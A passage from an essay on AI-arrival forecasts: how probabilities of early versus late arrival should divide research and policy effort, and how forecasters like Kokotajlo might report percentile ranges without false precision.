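The bottom two rows use the two TED-AI forecasts from the previous section, which start at 35% and 65% by the end of 2027 and add a 20% chance in each later year. Under those forecasts, writing a book begins to look like a poor choice, though a few slow projects may be seven times as valuable as the alternative. Ord guessed that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. That share must be lower for anyone who accepts the November forecasts.

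One reader of the essay agreed with the wide range but thought most people should concentrate on early arrival. The reader gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, but argued less from those probabilities than from how much good the work does in each case. The reader thought early arrival was more dangerous, had fewer people preparing for it, and was easier to plan for because the world would resemble today's. The reader also expected that work aimed at early arrival would more often remain useful if AI came late than the reverse.

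Ord could accept all of that without changing his probabilities. With a 20% chance of early arrival and an 80% chance of late arrival, work aimed at the early case has the same expected value as work aimed at the late case if it does four times as much good when its case occurs. Two people who share a forecast can still divide their effort differently because they disagree about whether early-case work does that much more good, and a better forecast of the arrival date won't settle that disagreement.

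The claim about transfer seems right for some technical work, such as tests that detect dangerous behaviour, which people can adapt as models change. It is weaker for politics, where compromises made to win over the current government may become a burden under the next one. A community doesn't have to prepare for a single date, because its members can work on different things. There is still a case for some slow projects even if most effort goes towards preparing for early arrival.

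Another reader thought that too much of the preparation for early arrival is AI safety research. The sooner AI arrives, the less likely that research is to finish in time, so this reader would put more effort into delaying AI.

People can agree on what to do while the range is still wide. According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even Erdil's lower probability of an early intelligence explosion is high enough to require a serious plan.

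### The objection about false precision

Reporting a full distribution as a table of percentiles may lead people to mistake a guess for a measurement. The reader who quoted Kokotajlo's 10th percentile for superintelligence also quoted his 90th, which was 2195. Nobody has evidence that distinguishes 2195 from 2150, and many of the model's inputs are guesses.

Leaving out the percentiles makes this worse, though. Ord points out that almost everyone would take "four years" to mean something like three to five, but Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from about one year to more than 25. Three rough numbers show the forecaster's uncertainty better than one does.

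Whether the public can use three numbers is less clear. One of Ord's readers proposed reporting the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile, because American universities publish applicants' test scores in a similar way and families seem to manage. Another replied that this would confuse more than nine in ten of the people they knew. Ord suggested telling such audiences that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That wording was reasonable in spring 2026, but by November "can't rule out" was far too weak for forecasters who gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

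Vague words have the opposite problem from percentiles, since readers can attach almost any number to them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's clarification recommended a fixed vocabulary like the ones intelligence analysts use, in which each phrase stands for a stated range of probabilities. This would help if the newspaper printed the range next to the phrase.

Forecasters can avoid most of the false precision by rounding. Probabilities rounded to the nearest five percentage points are precise enough for most purposes, and a 90th percentile more than a century away could be reported as "after 2100". Forecasters can also publish their previous medians, which show how stable the current one is likely to be. Kokotajlo's AGI median, for example, has moved so far in both directions that the month in "December 2030" is too unstable to plan around.
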